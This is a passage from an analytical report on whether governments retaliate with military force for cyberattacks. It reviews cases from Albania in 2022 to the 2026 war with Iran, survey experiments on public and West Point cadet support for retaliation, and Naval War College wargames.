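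Albania's government has publicly come closer than any other to treating a cyberattack as grounds for collective defence. It had moved most of its public services online in spring 2022, and that July a cyberattack forced it to shut many of them down. A group called Homeland Justice claimed responsibility. It apparently objected to Albania sheltering the People's Mujahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group. DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Homeland Justice is one of several names used by hackers aligned with Iran's intelligence ministry, so the attacker was probably a state.

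In September 2022 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Another cyberattack hit Albania's border-control computers within days. Rama later said that Albania had considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty but decided against it.

This case meets two of the three conditions, since a state had attacked and the countries weren't fighting. Rama also considered a step that could have led to force. Albania had no realistic way to strike Iran alone, so the step was to ask stronger allies to treat the attack as their own problem. Albania therefore came close to making a formal request to NATO, which is some way short of coming close to war.

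Attackers targeted the power system of Poland, another NATO member, at the end of 2025. An official account carried by Vie publique, a French government publisher, describes the cyberattacks as coordinated, destructive and the first of their kind against an EU country. The attackers wanted to cut off electricity and heating for many people in winter. They seem to have failed, so we don't know how Poland would have responded if people had frozen.

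Criminals have also done damage that might have caused a crisis if a state had been responsible. Healey (2022), in *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After*, counts the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, among the incidents that came closest to a physical attack. Drivers queued for petrol on the US East Coast in May 2021, but the US government treated the attack mainly as a crime. Governments evidently consider who the attacker was and what they intended, as well as how much harm they did.

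### Hacking in place of air strikes

In June 2019 the sequence was reversed when President Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran but let a cyber operation go ahead. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Acknowledges Cyberattacks on Government Departments* describes the targets as Iranian military computer systems. American officials later told reporters that the operation had destroyed a database Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

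The United States and Iran were two states close to fighting but not at war. If hacking were highly provocative in a crisis, this case was a good chance to see it, but Iran did not retaliate violently.

It is unclear how much the cyber operation contributed to the calm. Trump was worried about deaths and might have cancelled the air strikes even without a cyber operation to use instead. The operation may have made it easier to hold back, or it may have gone ahead only because nobody had a reason to cancel that part of the plan.

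The calm also didn't last. Within seven months, a rocket attack in Iraq had killed an American contractor, an American drone had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Deaths drove each of those steps, and hacking had little to do with them. The cyber operation may have offered a way out of the first crisis, but it didn't settle the dispute that led to the next one.

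Iran and Israel had a similar exchange in the spring of 2020, this time with hacking on both sides. In April hackers tried to tamper with the controls of Israeli water facilities, and Israeli officials suspected Iran. In May a cyberattack caused long queues of ships and lorries at the Iranian port of Shahid Rajaee, and American newspapers reported that Israel was responsible. Israel was willing to bomb Iranian forces in Syria at the time, so a general reluctance to use force against Iran doesn't explain its choice of a cyberattack.

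### Cyber operations inside wars, 2022 to 2025

Russian hackers attacked the satellite company Viasat about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The attack was the first step of an invasion that Russia had been preparing for months. As a side effect, it cut remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Germany, a NATO member, didn't respond with force.

Two weeks into the invasion, Healey put the chance of cyber conflict escalating into a war between Russia and NATO at less than 10%. He described several ways it might happen. Russia might answer sanctions by disrupting Western banks or gas terminals, and the West might hack back. Putin might interpret Western operations against Russian officials' money as an attempt to overthrow the government. Western governments might disrupt Russian military networks to prevent massacres, thinking this safer than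 sending aircraft.

Something like the last of these seems to have happened on a modest scale. In June 2022 the head of US Cyber Command said that the United States had conducted offensive operations in support of Ukraine. Russia didn't attack NATO in response. This is better evidence for the optimists than even many cases of file theft, because the stakes were extremely high and both sides had nuclear weapons. The test is still partial because neither side is known to have launched the large attack on the other's banks or military networks that worried Healey most.

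Inside Ukraine, hacking mostly supplemented more destructive weapons. In October 2022 Russian hackers caused a power cut while Russia was firing missiles at the electricity grid, and the missiles did far more damage. The two countries were already at war, so it makes little sense to ask whether the hacking caused either side to fire. This fits Kostyuk and Zhukov's findings from the earlier fighting in the east.

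In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Wan (2026) notes that cyber operations in the war in Ukraine have affected satellites and triggered false missile alarms. Wan cites an earlier warning by SIPRI researchers that such incidents between nuclear-armed states could lead to conventional or even nuclear retaliation. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show whether that fear is justified.

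On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan. The two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. Hackers on both sides attacked websites throughout, but India launched its strikes because of the killings at Pahalgam.

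False reports of attacks were the more interesting cyber danger. Pakistani media claimed that hackers had shut down 70% of India's power grid, which the Indian government denied. Wan says mainstream news channels in both countries broadcast artificially generated content about strikes on strategic targets and captured territory. India's top military officer said the armed forces had devoted substantial resources to countering false stories. Wan thinks such disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict. That may be so, but a government can quickly check whether 70% of its power grid is down, while a false report of a hidden intrusion into a missile base would be much harder to disprove.

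Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 because of Iran's nuclear programme. During the twelve-day war, Predatory Sparrow, a group that many researchers link to Israel, said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. It also took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and sent it to addresses from which nobody could recover it. These operations might have been a serious provocation in another war, but by then Iran was already firing ballistic missiles at Israeli cities and had little room left to escalate.

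### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began a much larger campaign on 28 February 2026. *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the campaign's aim as weakening the Iranian government's military and strategic capabilities, which is plainly much broader than stopping hackers. The paper also mentions reports that cyber operations accompanied the bombing.

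The opening strikes did kill people who ran hacking operations. Forbes named Mohammad Mehdi Farhadi Ramin and Yahya Hosseini Panjaki as two who reportedly died. American prosecutors had charged Farhadi Ramin in 2020 with hacking aerospace and defence companies. Panjaki was a deputy intelligence minister, and cybersecurity sources told Forbes that he ran the unit that controlled Handala, a group known for attacks on Israeli politicians. He was the dead Handala leader in the June report in Israel National News, which said that a Telegram channel linked to the Revolutionary Guards had confirmed his role months after the opening strikes.

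Israel gave a reason other than hacking for killing him. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Israeli military announced the death of the ministry's deputy head for "Israel affairs", whom it called Sayed Yahya Hamidi. He is probably the same man, since the post and part of the name match. The military accused him of leading terrorist attacks on Jews, Western officials and opponents of the Iranian government. As with Junaid Hussain, the target had hacked and had also allegedly organised killings, and the alleged killings were enough to explain the strike.

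On 4 March Israel bombed a large military compound in eastern Tehran. Miller reports in *Israel says it knocked out Iran's cyber warfare headquarters* that the Israeli military said the site contained the Revolutionary Guards' cyber and electronic headquarters. Nobody outside Iran could tell how badly the strike had damaged the headquarters. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that Israeli officials wanted to reduce Iran's ability to conduct cyber operations and coordinate attacks during the war.

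This is the closest known case of one state using force against another because of hacking. The hackers worked for a state, and Israeli officials named its cyber operations as part of the reason for the strike. But Israel and Iran had already been at war for four days. Report.az's *IDF strikes major Iranian security compound in eastern Tehran* also lists the headquarters of several other organisations in the same compound, including those responsible for foreign operations, intelligence and suppressing protests. Israel would almost certainly have bombed the compound even if the hackers had worked somewhere else. The strike was also meant to prevent future operations, and Israel didn't present it as a response to any particular cyberattack.

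On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the damage disrupted about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region. The affected customers included banks and payment companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size.

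The drone strikes had effects usually associated with a major cyberattack, but they weren't a response to one. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of a barrage of drones and missiles that Iran launched against the Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A state already at war doesn't need to spend months breaking into a data center's network if it can hit the building with a drone.

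Iranian hackers were also active. Fortune (2026) reports that some Israelis fleeing a missile strike received a text message offering information about bomb shelters, with a link that installed spyware on Android phones, in an operation attributed to Iran. RANE lists compromised surveillance cameras and attacks by Iranian-linked activists on Israeli payment systems, Kuwaiti government websites and Jordanian petrol stations. In The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of ‘intensifying’ cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026), Israel's cyber chief puts the number of hostile incidents at about 1,600 in June 2025 and 4,800 in the 2026 war. The 2026 war lasted longer, so the daily rate may not have tripled.

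In these examples, the hacking followed the bombing. In August, during a pause in American strikes, Iran likewise threatened to respond with hacking and cuts to the global internet if the strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). Israel bombed about 15 military targets in Iran in June in response to missile fire, as the title of Israel National News' *After missile fire at Israel* (2026) indicates.

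### Whether anyone answered the attacks of autumn 2026 with force

By early December 2026, no government had publicly used force in reply to that autumn's cyberattacks. France is the most useful case because it wasn't at war with Iran, it blamed a branch of the Iranian state for attacking its shops, and the attack had started fires. *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the French government called it the first cyber campaign on its territory carried out purely for sabotage.

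France and Iran were also already on very bad terms. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Expulsion of two employees of the Iranian Embassy in France* (2026), Iranian security services attacked two employees of the French embassy in Iran on 19 July, and France expelled two Iranian embassy employees a month later. France therefore chose diplomatic and legal measures in response to the cyberattack even though it already had the kind of quarrel that might be needed for a cyberattack to push a government into using force.

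France reserved the right to take further measures, including undisclosed ones, so it may have hacked back secretly or may yet do so. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Poireault that attackers learn from weak responses that the cost of such attacks is "close to zero." French restraint may lead Iran to conclude that it can try something worse.

A second wave of attacks hit more than 100 shops and other sites in at least ten other European countries in early November. Matthews reports that researchers didn't know whether the same hackers were responsible. ABC News reports that the November attacks affected refrigerators at French blood banks, and some staff had to move blood to other cold stores. Poireault notes that France's accusation against Iran doesn't cover the attack on the blood service. The victims therefore had no known attacker to retaliate against.

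The American case is easier to misread. Hackers attacked US water systems in the summer of 2026. In November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that Iranian and Iranian-backed actors had targeted water, energy, health care, transport and finance since the war began. The United States bombed an Iranian air defence system on 6 November. A researcher who counted every use of force within a year of a cyberattack as a possible armed reply would include this bombing.

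The US strike on an Iranian air defense system was almost certainly not a response to a cyberattack. The target had no obvious connection with hacking, and *US strikes Iran air defense system* (Viviani, 2026) reports that a day later the military announced an effort to stop Iran moving advanced weapons and materials across its land borders, which fits the wider war. The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief* reports that Mullin also said most of the earlier cyberattacks had caused only limited, local disruption.

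Even while bombing Iran during the war, the United States pursued some Iranian hackers with the tools a government uses against criminals and spies. In September the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Amir Yaryab, a senior officer in the Guards' cyber command, according to Al-Monitor's *Who is Amir Yaryab, IRGC’s cyber commander in US crosshairs?* (2026). The FBI was also working with companies and allied governments on the hackers' attacks.

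American officials also avoided mistakenly blaming Iran for several system failures in November. Within days of each other, a fault in the air traffic control system grounded flights across the country, several large banks had online outages, and the NSA's classified communications network had technical problems. Iran was an obvious suspect because the United States was at war with it and it had been attacking American infrastructure. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures were unrelated and that officials had found no evidence of hostile involvement. Other officials attributed them to software updates and new hardware.

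This is a small piece of evidence against Acton's fear that a government in a crisis would blame an enemy for an ordinary fault. But the failures were visible, and engineers had several days to find the causes. Officials who thought a missile attack was only minutes away would not have time to do that.

### What the cases add to the statistics

The datasets contain very few armed replies to cyber operations, and the cases help explain why. Most of the victims lacked a good military option because the attacker was much stronger or because they learned too late who was responsible. Examples are Iran after Stuxnet, Ukraine after the blackouts and Albania in 2022. Their restraint is weak evidence that a powerful victim would hold back if it could identify the attacker quickly and confidently. France comes closest to being such a victim, although it took four weeks to name Iran.

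The number of relevant cases is also tiny. Five of the attacks described here hit states that weren't openly fighting the attacker: Stuxnet, NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine, and the attacks on Albania, Poland and France. None drew a known armed reply. Under the simple model used for the datasets, five such cases give an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

So the number of cases alone can't rule out a risk of almost one in two. The real risk is probably much lower, because the public record contains no sign that any of these victims was close to ordering air strikes. Albania is the only one whose leader has said it considered Article 5. But this judgement depends on what governments have chosen to reveal about their discussions.

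Since the bombing of the cyber headquarters in Tehran during the 2026 war, researchers can't easily say that no state has used force against another because of hacking, unless they add "outside an existing war". If there is a firebreak between hacking and bombing, it may help to stop wars from starting, but it doesn't protect hackers once a war has begun, when they become targets like any other military unit.

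Crises between nuclear powers remain the largest gap in the evidence. No nuclear-armed state is known to have discovered a serious attack on its military networks while it was still deciding whether to fight. The American operation against Iran in June 2019 took place during a crisis and was followed by calm, but it was limited, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. In Kashmir, the shooting started before hacking could have made much difference.

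## Survey experiments on retaliation for cyber and physical attacks

Survey experiments can test whether people say they would react differently to a hack than to a missile strike that did the same harm. Real cases can't show how the victim of a hack would have reacted to the missile. Researchers write several versions of a story about an attack, changing details such as the weapon, and give each participant one version at random. If people who read about a bombing want revenge more than people who read about an equally deadly hack, the weapon is probably the reason.

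### What people might be responding to

Under the firebreak theory, the means of attack matter, so people should want a less forceful response to a hack than to an equally deadly bombing. Under the rival effects theory, only the harm matters. The *Tallinn Manual* takes roughly this approach to the law. Under a newer theory, covertness matters most. Cyberattacks are often slow to discover and hard to trace, and people may hold back for those reasons. If so, they should hold back just as much after a bombing by an unknown attacker.

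The theories lead to different forecasts. If people judge attacks only by their effects, restraint could end with the first hack that kills a lot of people, but it might survive if there is a firebreak between cyber and physical attacks. If people hold back because cyber attacks are covert, faster and more certain attribution would make retaliation more likely, although governments usually treat better attribution as a way to make the world safer.

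Farrell and Glaser (2017) argue that a government should choose its response to an attack by what the response will achieve, not by the kind of weapon. On this reasoning, the United States should sometimes answer a cyberattack with conventional force. But they also consider what they call saliencies and norms. Rivals may care about salient lines, which are boundaries that both sides notice and expect each other to notice. The Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling observed that two armies can settle on "no gas" as a limit much more easily than "some gas". "No missiles in reply to hacking" is similarly simple, but it only works if both sides see the line. A government that thinks purely about effects might consider a missile an equal response to a cyberattack, and so escalate inadvertently.

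### The power plant experiment

The best-known evidence for a firebreak is an experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant read about an attack on a US power plant. The nine versions of the attack, which Schneider lists in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, combined three means (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life and nuclear fallout).

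Kreps and Schneider described some of the results in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with air strikes was:

- 42% if it was a cyberattack
- 55% if it was a conventional attack
- 62% if it was a nuclear attack.

So support for air strikes was 13 percentage points lower when hackers had caused the same number of deaths. That estimate is quite uncertain. If Kreps and Schneider divided participants evenly, only about 120 people read each story, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 point to 25. They also report that people were less willing to retaliate for cyberattacks in general when the consequences were the same, which is firmer evidence than this one comparison.

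The 42% matters as much as the gap, because a president who wanted to bomb a country after a deadly cyberattack would have that share of Americans in favour before trying to persuade the public. The firebreak in this experiment is reluctance among some people, which would do little to stop a determined leader.

It's also unclear why the word "cyber" lowered support. Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons:

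- No cyberattack has killed thousands of people, so participants may have struggled to imagine one.
- It is harder to be sure who carried out a cyberattack.
- Deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later.
- Hacking involves no bombs or bullets, so it may be less frightening.

Only the last of these is plainly about the means of attack. Doubt about who attacked is part of the covertness theory, and the delay concerns how the harm arrives. People would stop finding such an attack hard to imagine as soon as one happened. Kreps and Schneider kept the stated damage equal, but readers fill in whatever a story leaves out, probably differently for a hack than for an air strike.

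Some participants may also have opposed retaliation, even for attacks they thought were terrible, because they feared a long cyber conflict. In *The Cybersecurity 202*, Marks (2019) reports that people often opposed such a conflict because the United States depends more on the internet than its rivals and would suffer more.

Kreps and Schneider wrote their article when the Trump administration was reportedly planning to threaten nuclear retaliation for major cyberattacks on infrastructure. They argued that rivals wouldn't believe such a threat, because Americans would see nuclear retaliation as excessive.

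### Attacks that kill

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that the gap in support for retaliation between cyber and physical attacks disappeared when the attacks killed people. The researchers showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel professionally made television news reports about a cyber or physical terrorist attack on a railway, while a control group saw no report. In the lethal versions, a train derailed, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal versions, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards.

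Participants then rated their support for retaliatory strikes from 1 to 6. Compared with support after the lethal conventional attack, support was about the same after the lethal cyberattack and about 0.4 points lower after the non-lethal one. Shandler and colleagues call this a lethality threshold, meaning that people react more mildly to cyberattacks than to conventional attacks unless the cyberattacks kill someone.

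The difference of 0.4 points on this scale between people who saw a derailment and people who saw a credit card hack is modest. The survey measured political views from 1 (left) to 7 (right), and each step to the right raised support for strikes by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Two people two steps apart would therefore typically differ by at least as much.

There are three other reasons for caution about the lethality threshold. First, the scale averaged support for missile strikes with support for cyber strikes, so someone with a high score may not have wanted armed force. Second, the control group supported strikes as strongly as people who had watched a deadly attack. A follow-up experiment with 737 people suggested that the control group had imagined an attack with many deaths. That explanation is plausible, but it means there was no neutral baseline. Third, the type of attack made almost no difference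 to support for strikes among the 607 American participants, and most of the effect came from British and Israeli participants.

Kreps and Schneider found that Americans' support for retaliation differed between cyber and physical attacks, but Shandler and colleagues found that it barely depended on whether the attack was cyber or physical, or on how lethal it was. Each group in the American part of the railway experiment had only about 120 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

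Shandler and colleagues also found that both cyber and conventional attacks made people angrier, and that angrier people wanted more retaliation. They estimate that anger accounted for about 0.10 points of extra support for retaliation after cyberattacks and 0.11 after conventional ones. Anxiety and a sense of threat did not explain the increase, although other researchers have found that threat perception does matter. If anger is the main cause, how leaders talk about an attack could affect demands for revenge as much as the attack itself.

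Two other studies also found that casualties increase support for stronger retaliation. In *Warring from the virtual to the real* (2017), Kreps and Das found that support for air strikes after a cyberattack was much higher when the attack caused American casualties than when it caused economic damage. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Leal and Musgrave used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a hypothetical attack at once to estimate the effect of each. Americans generally wanted to answer hacking with hacking, but they were willing to go further as deaths and economic damage rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation against states and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers.

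Leal and Musgrave, however, found that support for severe retaliation rose gradually as people judged attacks to be worse, with no sharp threshold. According to Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*, billions of dollars in damage drew about the same response as several deaths, while the attacker's motive and the type of target mattered less. This counts against Shandler and colleagues' idea that deaths are the threshold. An attack on a payment system that caused large enough losses could make people as angry as one that killed a few people.

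These findings rule out a firebreak so strong that the amount of harm makes no difference, but they don't show that only harm matters. People could want more retaliation after deadlier attacks of every kind and still want less after a cyberattack than after an equally deadly physical attack.

### Doubt about the attacker

*Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) tried to separate the effect of using a cyber weapon from the effect of the secrecy that usually goes with it. The survey experiment varied the means of an attack, its effects, how certain the government was about the attacker, and how long identifying the attacker took. Covertness, meaning uncertain or slow attribution, affected support for retaliation more than the attack's means or effects did, and it reduced support after physical attacks too.

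If they are right, much of the apparent firebreak in earlier experiments arose because participants assumed that the attacker could be identified with certainty after an air strike but not after a cyberattack. The restraint would then weaken as governments got better at attribution, and it would be weak whenever the attacker was obvious or boasted about the attack.

Hedgecock and Sukin found no evidence for the effects theory, because support for retaliation was high regardless of an attack's scale. This is hard to reconcile with the three studies in which deaths increased support. People may want some response to nearly any attack, with the amount of harm mainly affecting how severe a response they want. Leal and Musgrave's results fit that explanation, but it needs a direct test.

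The effect of uncertainty also depends on who the suspect is. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans and found that less certain attribution lowered support for retaliation. But when the evidence was unclear, people relied on what they already thought of the suspected country, and they gave allies the benefit of the doubt much more readily than rivals. Uncertainty would therefore restrain retaliation least in a crisis between enemies, where a mistake would be most dangerous. Officials who assumed that Iraq was behind the Solar Sunrise intrusions in 1998 reasoned in much the same way.

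Uncertainty about the attacker may also misdirect retaliation instead of preventing it. In the railway experiment, people who saw the deadly cyberattack wanted strikes even though the news report said the attacker was unidentified. Shandler and colleagues point to research on "vicarious retribution", in which angry people support punishing someone who merely resembles the culprit. By contrast, *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* found that people in the United States, Britain and Israel tended not to call an attack cyberterrorism if the attacker was unknown. People might be less willing to retaliate for an attack they don't call cyberterrorism, but that experiment didn't measure support for retaliation.

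Most people know little about hacking, which makes these survey answers less stable. Ryan Shandler said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that people are terrified of cyberattacks but "don't fully understand them". Researchers disagree about how this affects public support for retaliation. People who can't tell a serious hack from a minor one may demand a forceful reply to both. But Shandler has also argued that the confusion helps leaders use cyber operations as a way out of a conflict, because the public may accept one as revenge.

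### The West Point experiment

Military officers know more about these subjects, and some will have to recommend a response. Sukin and Hedgecock ran their 2026 experiment on 735 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets read that an attacker had crossed into Somalia and fought American forces in a coastal city. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor.

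The experiment tested deniability more than uncertainty about who attacked. Every cadet knew who had carried out the attack, but Iran could disown the insurgents, and a cyberattack is easier to disown than an armed attack.

Each cadet chose one response: use physical force, a cyber operation or sanctions against either the insurgents or a state, denounce the attack, or do nothing. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it moved from hacking to physical force, or from insurgents to the state behind them. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. After attacks by insurgents, 27.5% escalated, compared with 13.5% after attacks by the Iranian army.

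Yet cadets favored milder retaliation after deniable attacks. When the attacker was the Iranian army, 27% of cadets wanted to attack Iran physically, compared with 7% when it was a group sponsored by Iran. But 71% of the cadets who read about the sponsored group thought its ties to Iran were strong.

Sukin and Hedgecock explain this by comparing escalation to climbing a ladder. Deniable attacks start near the bottom, where going up a rung carries little risk and leaves the conflict small, while armed attacks by a state start near the top, where the next step could be disastrous. Many cadets described their choices in these terms. The most common word stem in their explanations was "proport", as in "proportional", and one cadet wanted to get "the point across in the safest manner".

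The method of counting probably exaggerates the first half of this finding. Someone who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate at all, because a physical attack on Iran was the strongest option available and only matched what Iran had done. Sukin and Hedgecock recognise the problem and compare the cadets' choices with what random choices would have produced. Here are the results for attacks by insurgents sponsored by Iran:

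| Attack | Who is choosing | Milder response | Matching response | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cadets | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyber | Random choice | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed | Cadets | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Armed | Random choice | 57% | 14% | 29% |

Escalation was 45 percentage points more common after the cyberattack than after the armed one. If respondents had chosen at random, the gap would have been 14 points, so the list of options can't explain the whole difference.

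But random choice is the wrong comparison for cadets with firm opinions. A cadet who would want to bomb the insurgents whatever they had done counts as escalating after a cyberattack but as matching after an armed attack. If all the cadets were like this, the survey would show a large difference in "escalation" even though the type of attack had not influenced any of them.

A simpler measure is the share of cadets who wanted physical force of any kind. The regressions allow a rough calculation. Compared with an armed attack, a cyberattack raised the share choosing a cyber response by 32.3 points, and the share choosing either a cyber or a physical response by 5.7 points. The change in the share choosing physical force is the difference between these:

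5.7 − 32.3 = −26.6 points.

Cadets were about 27 points less likely to want physical force after a cyberattack than after an armed attack with the same casualties. That is twice the gap Kreps and Schneider found among the public. Sukin and Hedgecock criticise the firebreak theory, but their data include some of the best evidence that the means of attack matter.

Their criticism does hold against a stronger version of the theory, that conflicts started by hacking stay inside computer networks. About a third of cadets chose physical force in response to a cyberattack, so the firebreak is not reliable. Only 12% chose a cyber response to an armed attack, which is also evidence against the idea that soldiers see hacking as a way to de-escalate.

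The results also differ from those of the same researchers' 2023 study, in which uncertainty about the attacker made people less willing to retaliate. West Point cadets were no less willing to respond with hacking or physical force when insurgents carried out the attack instead of the Iranian army, but their target shifted from Iran to the insurgents. Both findings could hold if doubt and deniability have different effects. People who don't know who attacked them may wait, while people who know but face a denial may retaliate against the attacker's weaker partner.

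In the story, attackers crossed a border to carry out a cyberattack, and there was no explanation of how the hacking caused casualties. Some cadets may have pictured fighters nearby, who would be much easier to attack physically than hackers in Tehran. An experiment about a hack launched from another continent might find less support for physical force.

### From survey answers to government decisions

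People in these experiments could support an air strike without risking the war that a real one can start. One poll asked about a real cyberattack. After Russian hackers used a software update from the company SolarWinds to spy on US government agencies, researchers asked 2,500 Americans which response they preferred. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reports that over 57% chose a non-offensive one. This suggests that people are also restrained when the attack is real, but SolarWinds was espionage and killed no one.

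The participants were mostly American, and the railway experiment shows that nationality can matter. None of these experiments included people from China, Russia or Iran. A firebreak that only Americans recognise would give little protection in a crisis with a country that judges attacks by their effects. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a little evidence from other countries. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that political elites in the United States, Singapore and India see a military action as more escalatory when it is more visible. His finding is closer to the covertness theory than to the effects theory.

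The largest gap is between public opinion and what leaders do. Voters can put pressure on a government, but they don't choose the target or see the intelligence. Public reluctance makes it easier for leaders to hold back but doesn't stop them from attacking. Governments also often show restraint when the public is angry, though that anger may make restraint harder. Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, whom Sukin and Hedgecock also cite, found that states tend to look for face-saving ways to calm things down after a cyberattack, even when they are confident about who did it.

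Cadets are closer to the people who would decide, but not very close. They tend to be more hawkish than civilians, and 61.5% of those in the experiment agreed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed. As junior officers, they might decide how to answer a small attack in the field, but not whether to bomb Iran. Wargames with experienced officials simulate that decision more closely.

For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. It seems fairly likely that many people, at least in the United States, want less force after a hack than after a bombing that does the same harm. The experiments don't show that a real government would be 13 or 27 points less likely to use force.

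### An experiment that would separate the theories

Most of these experiments can't distinguish between the theories because a typical cyberattack differs from a typical bombing in both means and covertness. A better test would compare responses to an open cyberattack and a secret bombing that cause the same number of deaths. Some participants would read about a cyberattack whose perpetrator is identified immediately and with certainty. Others would read about a bombing whose perpetrator investigators only tentatively identify months later.

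| Comparison, with equal deaths | If means matter | If only effects matter | If covertness matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open air strike and open cyberattack | More support for force after the air strike | No difference | No difference |
| Secret bombing and open cyberattack | More support after the bombing | No difference | More support after the cyberattack |
| Secret cyberattack and open cyberattack | No difference | No difference | More support after the open attack |

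The comparison between the secret bombing and the open cyberattack is the most useful because each theory predicts a different result. If the means of attack and its secrecy both mattered, their effects could cancel out in this comparison, and researchers would need the other two comparisons to detect them.

Hedgecock and Sukin's 2023 experiment is the closest to this design, and its results favour covertness as the explanation for restraint. A more decisive version would repeat each comparison with no deaths, ten deaths and thousands of deaths, to test whether restraint fades as attacks get worse. It would also specify how the victims died and how soon, so that respondents couldn't make different assumptions about hacks and bombs. Finally, it would measure support for physical force separately from support for hacking back, because combining them hides the step to physical force, which matters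 most.

The groups would need to be much larger than in most of the existing work. With support near 50%, researchers need about 230 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points, and about 1,570 for a gap of 5 points. Groups that large are affordable in a public survey, but there are too few senior officials to fill them. The practical approach would be to run the full design on the public in several rival countries, then give officials only the scenarios with the secret bombing and the open cyberattack.

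## Wargames on the use of cyber operations in a crisis

Wargames resemble government decision-making more closely than surveys do, because small groups, sometimes including experienced officials, spend hours arguing over a plan. Researchers have used them to test two opposing claims about cyber operations in a crisis. One is that cyber operations are off-ramps, giving leaders an alternative to military strikes. The other is that they make war more likely, because a rival under pressure will misread them.

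### What a wargame can show

In a wargame, people play decision-makers in an imagined conflict. Political scientists use wargames to study events that are rare or hard to observe, as Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) explain in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*. A nuclear crisis that involves hacking is both rare and hard to observe. Researchers can turn a wargame, like a survey, into an experiment by giving groups different versions of the crisis.

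In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off in game design between realism, player engagement and ease of analysis. If a game uses real countries, players may act on what they already believe about China or the United States. Using invented countries only partly solves this problem. In SIGNAL, a nuclear game that some of these researchers designed, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia, although nothing on the map identified it as Russia.

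The most important design choice in these wargames is whether the opponent is live or scripted. A live opponent makes players face the consequences of their moves, but every game then unfolds differently, so the results are hard to compare. Many researchers therefore script the opponent's behaviour in advance. Scripted games can show what players choose and what reasons they give, but not how the other side would react. This is a serious gap, because whether a cyber operation calms a crisis depends on that reaction.

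Wargames cannot establish the probability of a real war. Nobody dies if a player makes a bad decision, which may make players bolder than real leaders or more eager to look like responsible statesmen.

### Officials who held back

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* analyses six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In each game, 150 to 200 American government experts and senior leaders faced an international crisis and could use any instrument of national power to resolve it. The adversary, the players and the seriousness of the crisis varied between games.

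In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after carrying out destructive attacks with conventional weapons. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack. Many said they feared escalation, and some feared that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war."

None of the home teams in the six games chose to respond when the enemy hacked them, even when the attacks had effects in allied countries as bad as those of a nuclear weapon. The organisers had told them who was responsible, which counts against the theory that people hold back after cyberattacks mainly because they don't know whom to blame.

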